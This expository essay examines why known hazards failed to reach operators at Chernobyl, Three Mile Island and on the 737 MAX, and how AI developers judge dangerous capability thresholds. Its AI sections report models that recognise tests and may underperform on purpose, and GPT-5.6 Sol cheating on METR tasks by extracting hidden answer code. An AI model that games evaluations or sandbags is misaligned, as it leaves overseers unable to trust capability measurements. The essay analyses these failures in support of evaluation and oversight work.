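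Knight's accident shows how much that choice matters. In 38 of the shares it traded that morning, its orders helped to move the price by more than 5 per cent but not more than 10, so a breaker set at 10 per cent would not have stopped them. Knight also had its own interlock, which kept the price of an order within 9.5 per cent of the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, and it would not have corrected the fault anyway, because it limited the price of orders and the fault was in their number.

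An interlock can also fail together with the machine. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to software safety expert Nancy Leveson in *Medical Devices*. Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks, but the Therac-25 relied on software to keep the dose safe. Hackaday's *Killed by a machine* (2015) identifies the root causes as fatal bugs in that software and the lack of any hardware to stop the machine when the software was wrong. If one program both controls the beam and decides whether it is safe, a single error can defeat both functions. Leveson returned to the case thirty years later in *The Therac-25*, observing that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

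A safeguard added after an accident doesn't help if it guards against the wrong thing. The Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985 because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. The modification did not prevent an injury at Yakima that December, when a patient developed striped reddening of the skin after treatment. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that she went on receiving treatment and that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until later accidents had become clear.

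The Therac-25 accidents were fairly unusual in involving coding errors. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a condition that the machine will encounter. A hardware interlock built to the same requirements will have the same gap.

A safeguard can catch faults that its designers didn't foresee. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Such a control could have caught the fault even if nobody at the firm remembered Power Peg. Likewise, an independent device that measured the radiation and cut off the beam at a set dose could stop an overdose whichever line of code was wrong. The designer of such an interlock has to specify the harm, find a quantity that measures it and choose a limit, which is much easier than listing every possible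 fault.

Knight had a chance to do this ten months earlier. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data when the market opened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause.

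## When the maker knows and the operator does not

Knight Capital both wrote and ran the faulty program, but a machine's maker and operator are often different organisations. Sometimes the maker knows how the machine can become dangerous, but the danger remains because nobody has told the people operating it.

### Chernobyl's emergency shutdown

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a turbine generator. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency found this plausible at the time, but changed its view in the agency's 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident*, which reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission. The reactor's control rods had a serious flaw that the designers had known about for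 more than two years before the explosion.

A reactor's power grows when its *reactivity* is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction, so inserting them should lower the reactivity. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, nearly every rod had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so as the rod came down and the graphite pushed this water out, the reactivity rose at the bottom of the core. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so clearing the water took about three seconds.

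How much this mattered depended on the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the neutron absorption of the rods in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. According to calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown strongly reduced the reactivity at a margin of about 30 rods. At 15 rods, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and at 7 rods it increased the reactivity for the first eight seconds. A low margin also made the reactor more sensitive to boiling, because steam in the core then raised the power, which produced more steam.

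A later calculation put the margin at 8 rods about a minute before the accident. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, though nobody has established why. Three seconds later the instruments registered a dangerously fast rise in power, and six seconds after that, fuel channels bursting. The IAEA thinks that inserting the rods was probably decisive, but it isn't certain, because a failing pump or a broken fuel channel could have set off much the same accident.

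Wiener assumed that turning a machine off is safe once somebody knows to do it. At Chernobyl the off switch worked well while the reactivity margin was high but became dangerous as it fell. An operator who waited for clear evidence of danger before pressing the switch could have been worse off than one who pressed it early for no good reason.

Engineers had measured the effect of the graphite in late 1983, while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4. The scientists responsible for the design warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop in power might raise reactivity. They thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

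The chief design engineer then wrote to all the plants with this type of reactor. He said he intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This would have been a weak safeguard, since by the Soviet commission's calculation it still allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, and nobody added it to the operating rules. The IAEA reports a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, and that the matter was apparently forgotten.

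The plants had received a letter, but the operators still didn't know about the danger. Their instructions told them to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods, but described the margin as a means of keeping the power even across the core and didn't mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The operators also had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

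The operators did break the limit of 15 rods, and the IAEA still criticises them severely, above all for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. They might have been more careful if they had known what the limit was for. But obeying the rules would not always have protected them. The Soviet commission described a case in which a reactor was running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods, and its power then dropped automatically. Within about an hour, the margin could have fallen below 15 without any mistake by the operators, and shutting down as instructed could have caused the same accident.

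### Davis-Besse

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that also designed the one at Three Mile Island. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island would later do. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged.

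Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, realized that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. In February 1978 he asked the firm to give operators more precise instructions about when they could safely reduce the emergency water. The department that dealt with customers worried that his instructions might lead operators to fill the whole system with water, and asked another department for an opinion. The firm had still not sent the instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's warning. The President's Commission, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the firm had heeded it.

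The commission also found that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident. The firm had not told its customers about these failures or drawn attention to them in its training courses. A crew who knew about them would have had more reason to suspect that the valve was stuck open when the pipe behind it got hot.

Nobody seems to have decided to keep Dunn's warning secret, and the firm was not free to keep quiet about defects. Its licensing manager testified that the rules of the regulator, NRC, already required it to report certain matters. In October 1979 NRC began investigating whether Babcock & Wilcox had broken one of these rules. But NRC also had trouble passing on information. It too had looked into the Davis-Besse incident, and the President's Commission found that both the firm and the regulator had disregarded earlier warnings that operators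 needed clear instructions.

### The 737 MAX alert

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Each aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle of attack, and in both accidents a false reading from one of them made a flight control program called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. An alert reading "AOA DISAGREE" should have appeared on the pilots' displays whenever the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds.

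In 2017, within months of the first 737 MAX deliveries, Boeing's engineers found that the plane's angle-of-attack disagree alert worked only on aircraft fitted with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, an optional extra. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019) reports that only about a fifth of buyers had chosen the indicator. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines were among those that had not. Boeing decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and told neither the airlines nor the FAA.

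Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the alert as available only with the indicator. According to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019), the company did not tell the FAA what its engineers had found until then. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that an FAA official put the delay at 13 months. The following April, after the second crash, Boeing first publicly acknowledged that the alert should have been standard.

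Boeing maintained that the alert would have made no difference to the pilots. In a statement in *737 MAX Updates* (2019), the company said that pilots' checklists and training relied on other indicators. A second company review in December 2018 again found no safety issue, and the FAA's experts rated the missing alert a low risk. Creedy (2019), in *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017*, thought it unclear whether the alert would have changed the outcome.

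In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators nevertheless listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, more because of its effect on maintenance than on the pilots. The evening before the crash, the aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high, and that crew had managed to land. Because no alert had appeared, the crew could not report one, and the mechanics who worked on the aircraft before its fatal flight the next morning had no message directing them to the sensor.

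This shows a gap in Boeing's defence. Even if pilots don't need an alert to fly the aircraft, people on the ground can use it to decide that the aircraft shouldn't take off. The alert might not have prevented the accident, though, since the mechanics could have misread that clue as well.

More seriously, the investigators found that Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, which made it harder for the crew to understand why the nose kept going down.

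### Why the knowledge did not arrive

The sociologist Barry Turner, who studied British accident inquiries for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), argued that a disaster usually follows an *incubation period*, when events pile up that conflict with what people believe about the danger. People overlook or misread these events because the information is scattered among several organisations, because a more obvious problem takes up their attention, or because they dismiss complaints from outsiders. The period ends when something happens that nobody can explain away.

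Davis-Besse fits this description well. Nine stuck valves, Dunn's memo and the regulator's inquiry all pointed to the same danger, but nobody connected them. At Chernobyl the incubation period lasted more than ten years. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had shown that this type of reactor could be unstable, but officials attributed it to a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned the real cause.

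Turner's theory is less useful to somebody who has to act before an accident. He started with disasters and looked back for the warnings, so his method can't show how often similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. A large manufacturer may receive hundreds of worried memos a year, and Dunn's stands out now because an accident followed it.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people can notice a warning and still accept it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joint, and the design assumed hot gas would never damage them. From 1981, engineers repeatedly found damaged rings after flights. Each time they analysed the damage, concluded the joint would still hold, and treated similar damage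 on later flights as normal. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argued that the engineers and managers were mostly following the rules, contrary to the popular view that they had knowingly broken them to stay on schedule.

Part of Vaughan's account applies to Boeing. Boeing says it followed its standard process and twice concluded that the missing alert was acceptable. But it was judging one discrepancy rather than a series of growing ones, so its standards did not slide in the way Vaughan describes. Her theory fits the operators at Chernobyl better. They had run the reactor for hours on 25 April with a margin that the computer calculated as below 15 rods, and nothing had happened. People who can cross a limit without visible effect soon see it as a formality, especially if nobody has told them what it is for.

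Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), put less weight on what people believe and more on the kind of system they run. He thought that some systems are bound to have accidents because they have two features:

1. They are *interactively complex*, which means that their parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor can see at the time.
2. They are *tightly coupled*, which means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in.

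In a system with both features, small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody understands until it is too late. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

Chernobyl had both features. The rods, the steam and the uneven power across the core affected one another in ways the operators could not see, and the reactor was out of control within seconds. Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example, and the rising water level did mislead its operators. But in both cases engineers had already worked out the dangerous interaction and written it down. Perrow can reply that a nuclear plant has thousands of possible interactions, and that understanding a few of them won't prevent an accident caused by another. This is true and may explain why such plants will go on having accidents, but it doesn't explain why these two happened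 after engineers had described the danger.

### Organisations with few accidents

If Perrow is right, hazardous organisations should have serious accidents fairly often. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying some that hardly ever did, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations*. They train constantly and have people check one another's work. When things get busy, the person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. They also reward people for reporting mistakes, including their own.

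Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who later popularised this research, describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. A jet engine can suck in a loose tool, so the ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day his commander praised him at a formal ceremony. At Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, a senior engineer gave a more serious warning and could not get a decision in 13 months.

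The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it looked like a strong case for the optimists. The military had enormous resources, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. But in the archives he found a long series of near misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

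Sagan concluded that the good record was partly due to luck. He also argued that organisations learn less from near misses than the Berkeley researchers supposed, since people who know about a near miss may play it down because they expect blame. If so, a leader who hears of few mistakes can't tell whether few were made or many were hidden. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations manage to have so few accidents, and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent them for ever.

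That reply seems fair, but it leaves the theories hard to test, because a very good organisation and a fairly good but lucky one would both be expected to have few accidents. The research also covers how news travels within an organisation more fully than how it travels between two. The seaman and the officer who stopped the flights were on the same ship. Dunn's warning had to get past his own firm's customer service department and into another company's control room.

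### What a duty to report would change

An obvious remedy is to require makers to report the dangers they know about. How much this would help depends on where the information gets stuck. For a known fault to reach the operator, the maker has to notice it, see that it matters and pass it on. The operator's organisation then has to turn it into an instruction or a repair, and the person at the controls has to understand it. If each of these five things happens nine times in ten, independently, the warning gets through with a probability of

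0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If every maker obeyed a duty to report, this figure would rise to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If makers would otherwise pass on only one warning in ten, the duty would raise it from about 0.07 to 0.66. Such a duty therefore helps a great deal where makers recognise dangers and keep quiet, but not much where the weak steps are elsewhere.

Davis-Besse is the best case for such a duty. Dunn understood the danger, and operators at other plants could have followed his advice with almost no effort or expense. But the existing rules show that a report sent only to the regulator can get lost there, so the maker should have to tell every operator of the same design directly. There should also be a deadline, so that a question between two departments can't delay a warning for months.

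The Boeing alert is a reason to make manufacturers disclose every known difference between an aircraft and its manual, not just safety problems. Boeing had decided that this difference wasn't a safety problem, so a narrower duty would have given it little to report. The broader duty wouldn't have depended on that judgement, and airlines would have known in 2017. But operators who receive hundreds of trivial notices may treat them like false alarms, so the rule works better if makers keep a searchable list of minor differences for mechanics and send separate notices only for urgent ones.

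The chief design engineer had already written to the plants, so a duty to report would probably not have prevented the Chernobyl accident. The plants also needed a duty to act on the letter. A regulator could have required each plant to say in reply what it had changed and how it had told its operators, and could have shut down any plant that did not reply. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had no independent regulator with the power to do this.

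Reporting also does little to prevent the process Vaughan described. The engineers who found the damaged rings reported them, and their managers discussed the damage in formal reviews before later flights. Everyone involved could know the facts and still agree that the risk was acceptable. And no rule can make a maker report what it doesn't know, such as the cracks that had joined up on Aloha flight 243.

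Even when a warning arrives, it may not be enough. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months after Boeing's bulletin, when the existence of MCAS was public knowledge. At Chernobyl, the IAEA criticised the plant for running the reactor with its cooling water close to boiling and for not teaching its staff why this was dangerous. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test there, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the operators could not avoid such conditions. He argued that if a reactor can explode in them, it should be prohibited from operating, rather than the danger being explained to its staff.

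He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the Soviet authorities later had the control rods redesigned to remove the column of water beneath the graphite. Engineers also developed a separate emergency system that could insert its rods fully in 2.5 seconds instead of 18.

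## Whether AI developers can tell that a model has reached a dangerous capability

A duty to report a danger doesn't help if the maker hasn't recognised it. Companies that train large AI models often have this problem, because training can give a model abilities that nobody specified, and the companies discover these mostly by testing. Their safety policies therefore include *capability thresholds*, at which a company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches a threshold when it is able to do something specified as dangerous, even if it has never done it.

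OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its highest threshold for hacking "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI research, which a model reaches when AI doubles the pace at which AI improves.

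Developers can't measure any of these abilities directly. A company can't, for example, ask a novice to build a weapon to see whether its model helps, so testers use substitutes such as benchmark questions, staged break-ins and sessions with experts. People at the company then judge whether the results show that the model has the ability as defined.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model that breaks into a well-defended computer during a test has shown that it can, unless it had already seen the answer or found a way around the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called *elicitation*, and testers can never be certain that better elicitation wouldn't have produced a better result.

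One reason developers can miss a dangerous capability is that the model may succeed only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack on 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, and 20 attempts will all fail 36 per cent of the time. It takes about 60 straight failures to rule out a 5 per cent success rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who can try 100 times and recognise a success has a more than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one.

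More attempts don't help if every attempt uses a poor method. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It also lengthened the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. That probably improved each test, but it also left more time for a model to cross a threshold between tests.

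Safeguards can also hide an ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports hacking results for the version of a model that it offers to approved defenders, not for the default version, which refuses more requests. A test of the default version would partly measure its willingness to help. Results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. That figure is rough, but a tester with a small budget could miss what a company or a rich attacker would find.

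Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so a low score may reflect how a model behaves under test rather than what it can do. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to make a low score more credible. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading.

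All this makes it hard to set a warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level to allow for errors in the tests, as one can with a gauge whose largest error is known. Anthropic's first policy tried to include such a safety buffer, so that a model that triggered the warning would still have to be scaled up sixfold to become dangerous. The company later conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

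### Claude Opus 4 and the novices

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been for every earlier model. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks used as substitutes for weapons work. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections both for a model that reached a capability threshold and for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

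That second clause shifts the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test leads to more protection. Anthropic added classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons information. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights, which would slow a thief trying to copy such a large file. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

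Better scores on substitute tasks don't necessarily mean that a model would help someone in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested directly whether AI assistance helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Of those with AI assistance, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of biology tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

The trial can't establish that the models were harmless, though. The two groups were nearly equal in size, and the percentages correspond to four people succeeding in one and five in the other. A rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chances. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. It gives some reason to think the precaution with Opus 4 was unnecessary,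 but hardly any reason to be less cautious about a model released in late 2026.

### Twenty-five days with GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

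Both announcements used the same wording for the threshold, so the difference was in the evidence. In August OpenAI described its evaluations as preliminary. In September it reported that Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, which would make the score weak evidence. It therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

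Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the underlying computer once someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Successes like these can settle whether a model has a capability, which failures can't do. But they don't exactly match the definition, which requires attacks on "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". OpenAI's examples are one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, though the company said that its investigation as a whole led to its conclusion. Someone had to decide that these examples were enough. That decision seems reasonable, because a model that can break into a hardened browser could probably break into most other software.

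The dates also show that OpenAI learned of the ability after Astra had acquired it. OpenAI had trained Astra and was using it internally before the tests that prompted the August announcement, and nobody has said on which day of training it became this capable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI could take this precaution 25 days before it had decided that the model was over the limit, but not before anyone had run the tests.

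### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Tests of AI models can measure capability only up to a certain level. Above that level, a test can show that a model is capable, but not how capable. Models have reached that level on some of the best-known tests.

METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take over each of a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

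*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The hours are a person's working time, and the model may take much less.

To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and *b* is still 1, a model with a horizon of 50 hours would complete 76 per cent of them, and one with a horizon of 100 hours would complete 86 per cent. With ten such tasks, one more success would double the estimate. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

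The following month METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
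| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | The remaining tasks are a fair sample |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | An exploit is as good as a solution |

Under the first treatment, which METR normally uses, a failed test counts as evidence of inability even though the model never properly attempted the task. Under the last, the model gets credit for an ability it didn't demonstrate, though it did show some skill at finding weaknesses in software, which another threshold covers. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and said that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often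 a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion was probably right, but an evaluator who relies on the trend would struggle to detect a model that departs from it.

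The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between people, would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Equal proportional increases in horizon may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than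 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. These problems matter more for deciding whether a particular model has already reached a dangerous capability than for forecasting the next few years.

The measure could also be too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure favours tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work. METR itself has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it.

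In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one new task was to design a test of AI models, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. This kind of task is closer to research and leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but experts have to mark the results, and they may disagree.

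### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks more exact than the others because it contains a number. Its policy refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not doubling researchers' productivity.

Whether developers can tell that a model has reached a dangerous capability depends heavily on which indicator they choose. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These were informal polls, and people are bad at judging their own productivity. But even if the figure is several times too high, the staff would be far past a threshold based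 on productivity, while the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which Anthropic had invited to check, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

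METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The limit of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Outsiders without this data would have had even less evidence. Thezvi notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

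Two further questions about the definition affect the comparison with the threshold in opposite ways. METR compared the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster then than in 2018 to 2024, the present pace could be more than twice that of the earlier period, even though it is only 1.9 times that of the later one. But the threshold concerns only the speed-up that AI causes. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On the simplest calculation, AI alone then accounts for a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

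An average also lags behind a rate that is still rising. If the pace of progress climbed steadily from 1 to 3 times normal over a year, it would pass 2 after six months, but the average since the start would not reach 2 until the end of the year. It is uncertain whether Anthropic's pace has been climbing like this, but if it has, an estimate of "about 2" for the past year means the company passed the threshold some time ago.

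People who have seen the evidence still disagree about how to interpret it. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the threshold appears to have been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave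 outsiders having to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

### Acting as if the model had crossed

Since tests often can't rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can treat a model as dangerous until it has shown that the model isn't. Protections are then in place earlier than if the developer had waited for proof of danger. Anthropic had its protections running on the day it released Opus 4, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while still testing the model.

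The benefit depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection still have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it did not notice for eleven months, and that the company had to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. Developers also apply the precaution only to abilities they have thought of testing for.

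The burden of these safeguards falls partly on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers needed extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop work that had nothing to do with security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so other defenders had to wait for a tool that might have found their flaws before an attacker did. If Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what models do in practice, developers will impose some of these safeguards because of abilities that their models don't really have.

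Whether precautions are justified depends on how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. For weapons and large cyberattacks, even a fairly small probability can justify them. But "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 1 per cent or 60, which leaves the developer free to decide when the phrase applies. Anthropic used it for Opus 4 in 2025, but in 2026 it said publicly of its own research that it had not reached a threshold that it privately thought it might plausibly have passed.

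Several critics object to this freedom more than to the precaution itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Thezvi, writing about the August report, expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, though he would like them to honour it anyway. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously risky but still below the threshold. If he is right, the developer's opinion of the model matters more than the written limits that were supposed to constrain it.

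*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from 2025, criticises the company for breaking a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4 without having publicly defined them. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The criticism is fair about the promise, but somewhat overstated if it suggests that nobody could tell what Anthropic had ruled out. Two months before Opus 4's release, the company had published a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But outsiders couldn't see which protections would follow if a model reached that threshold.

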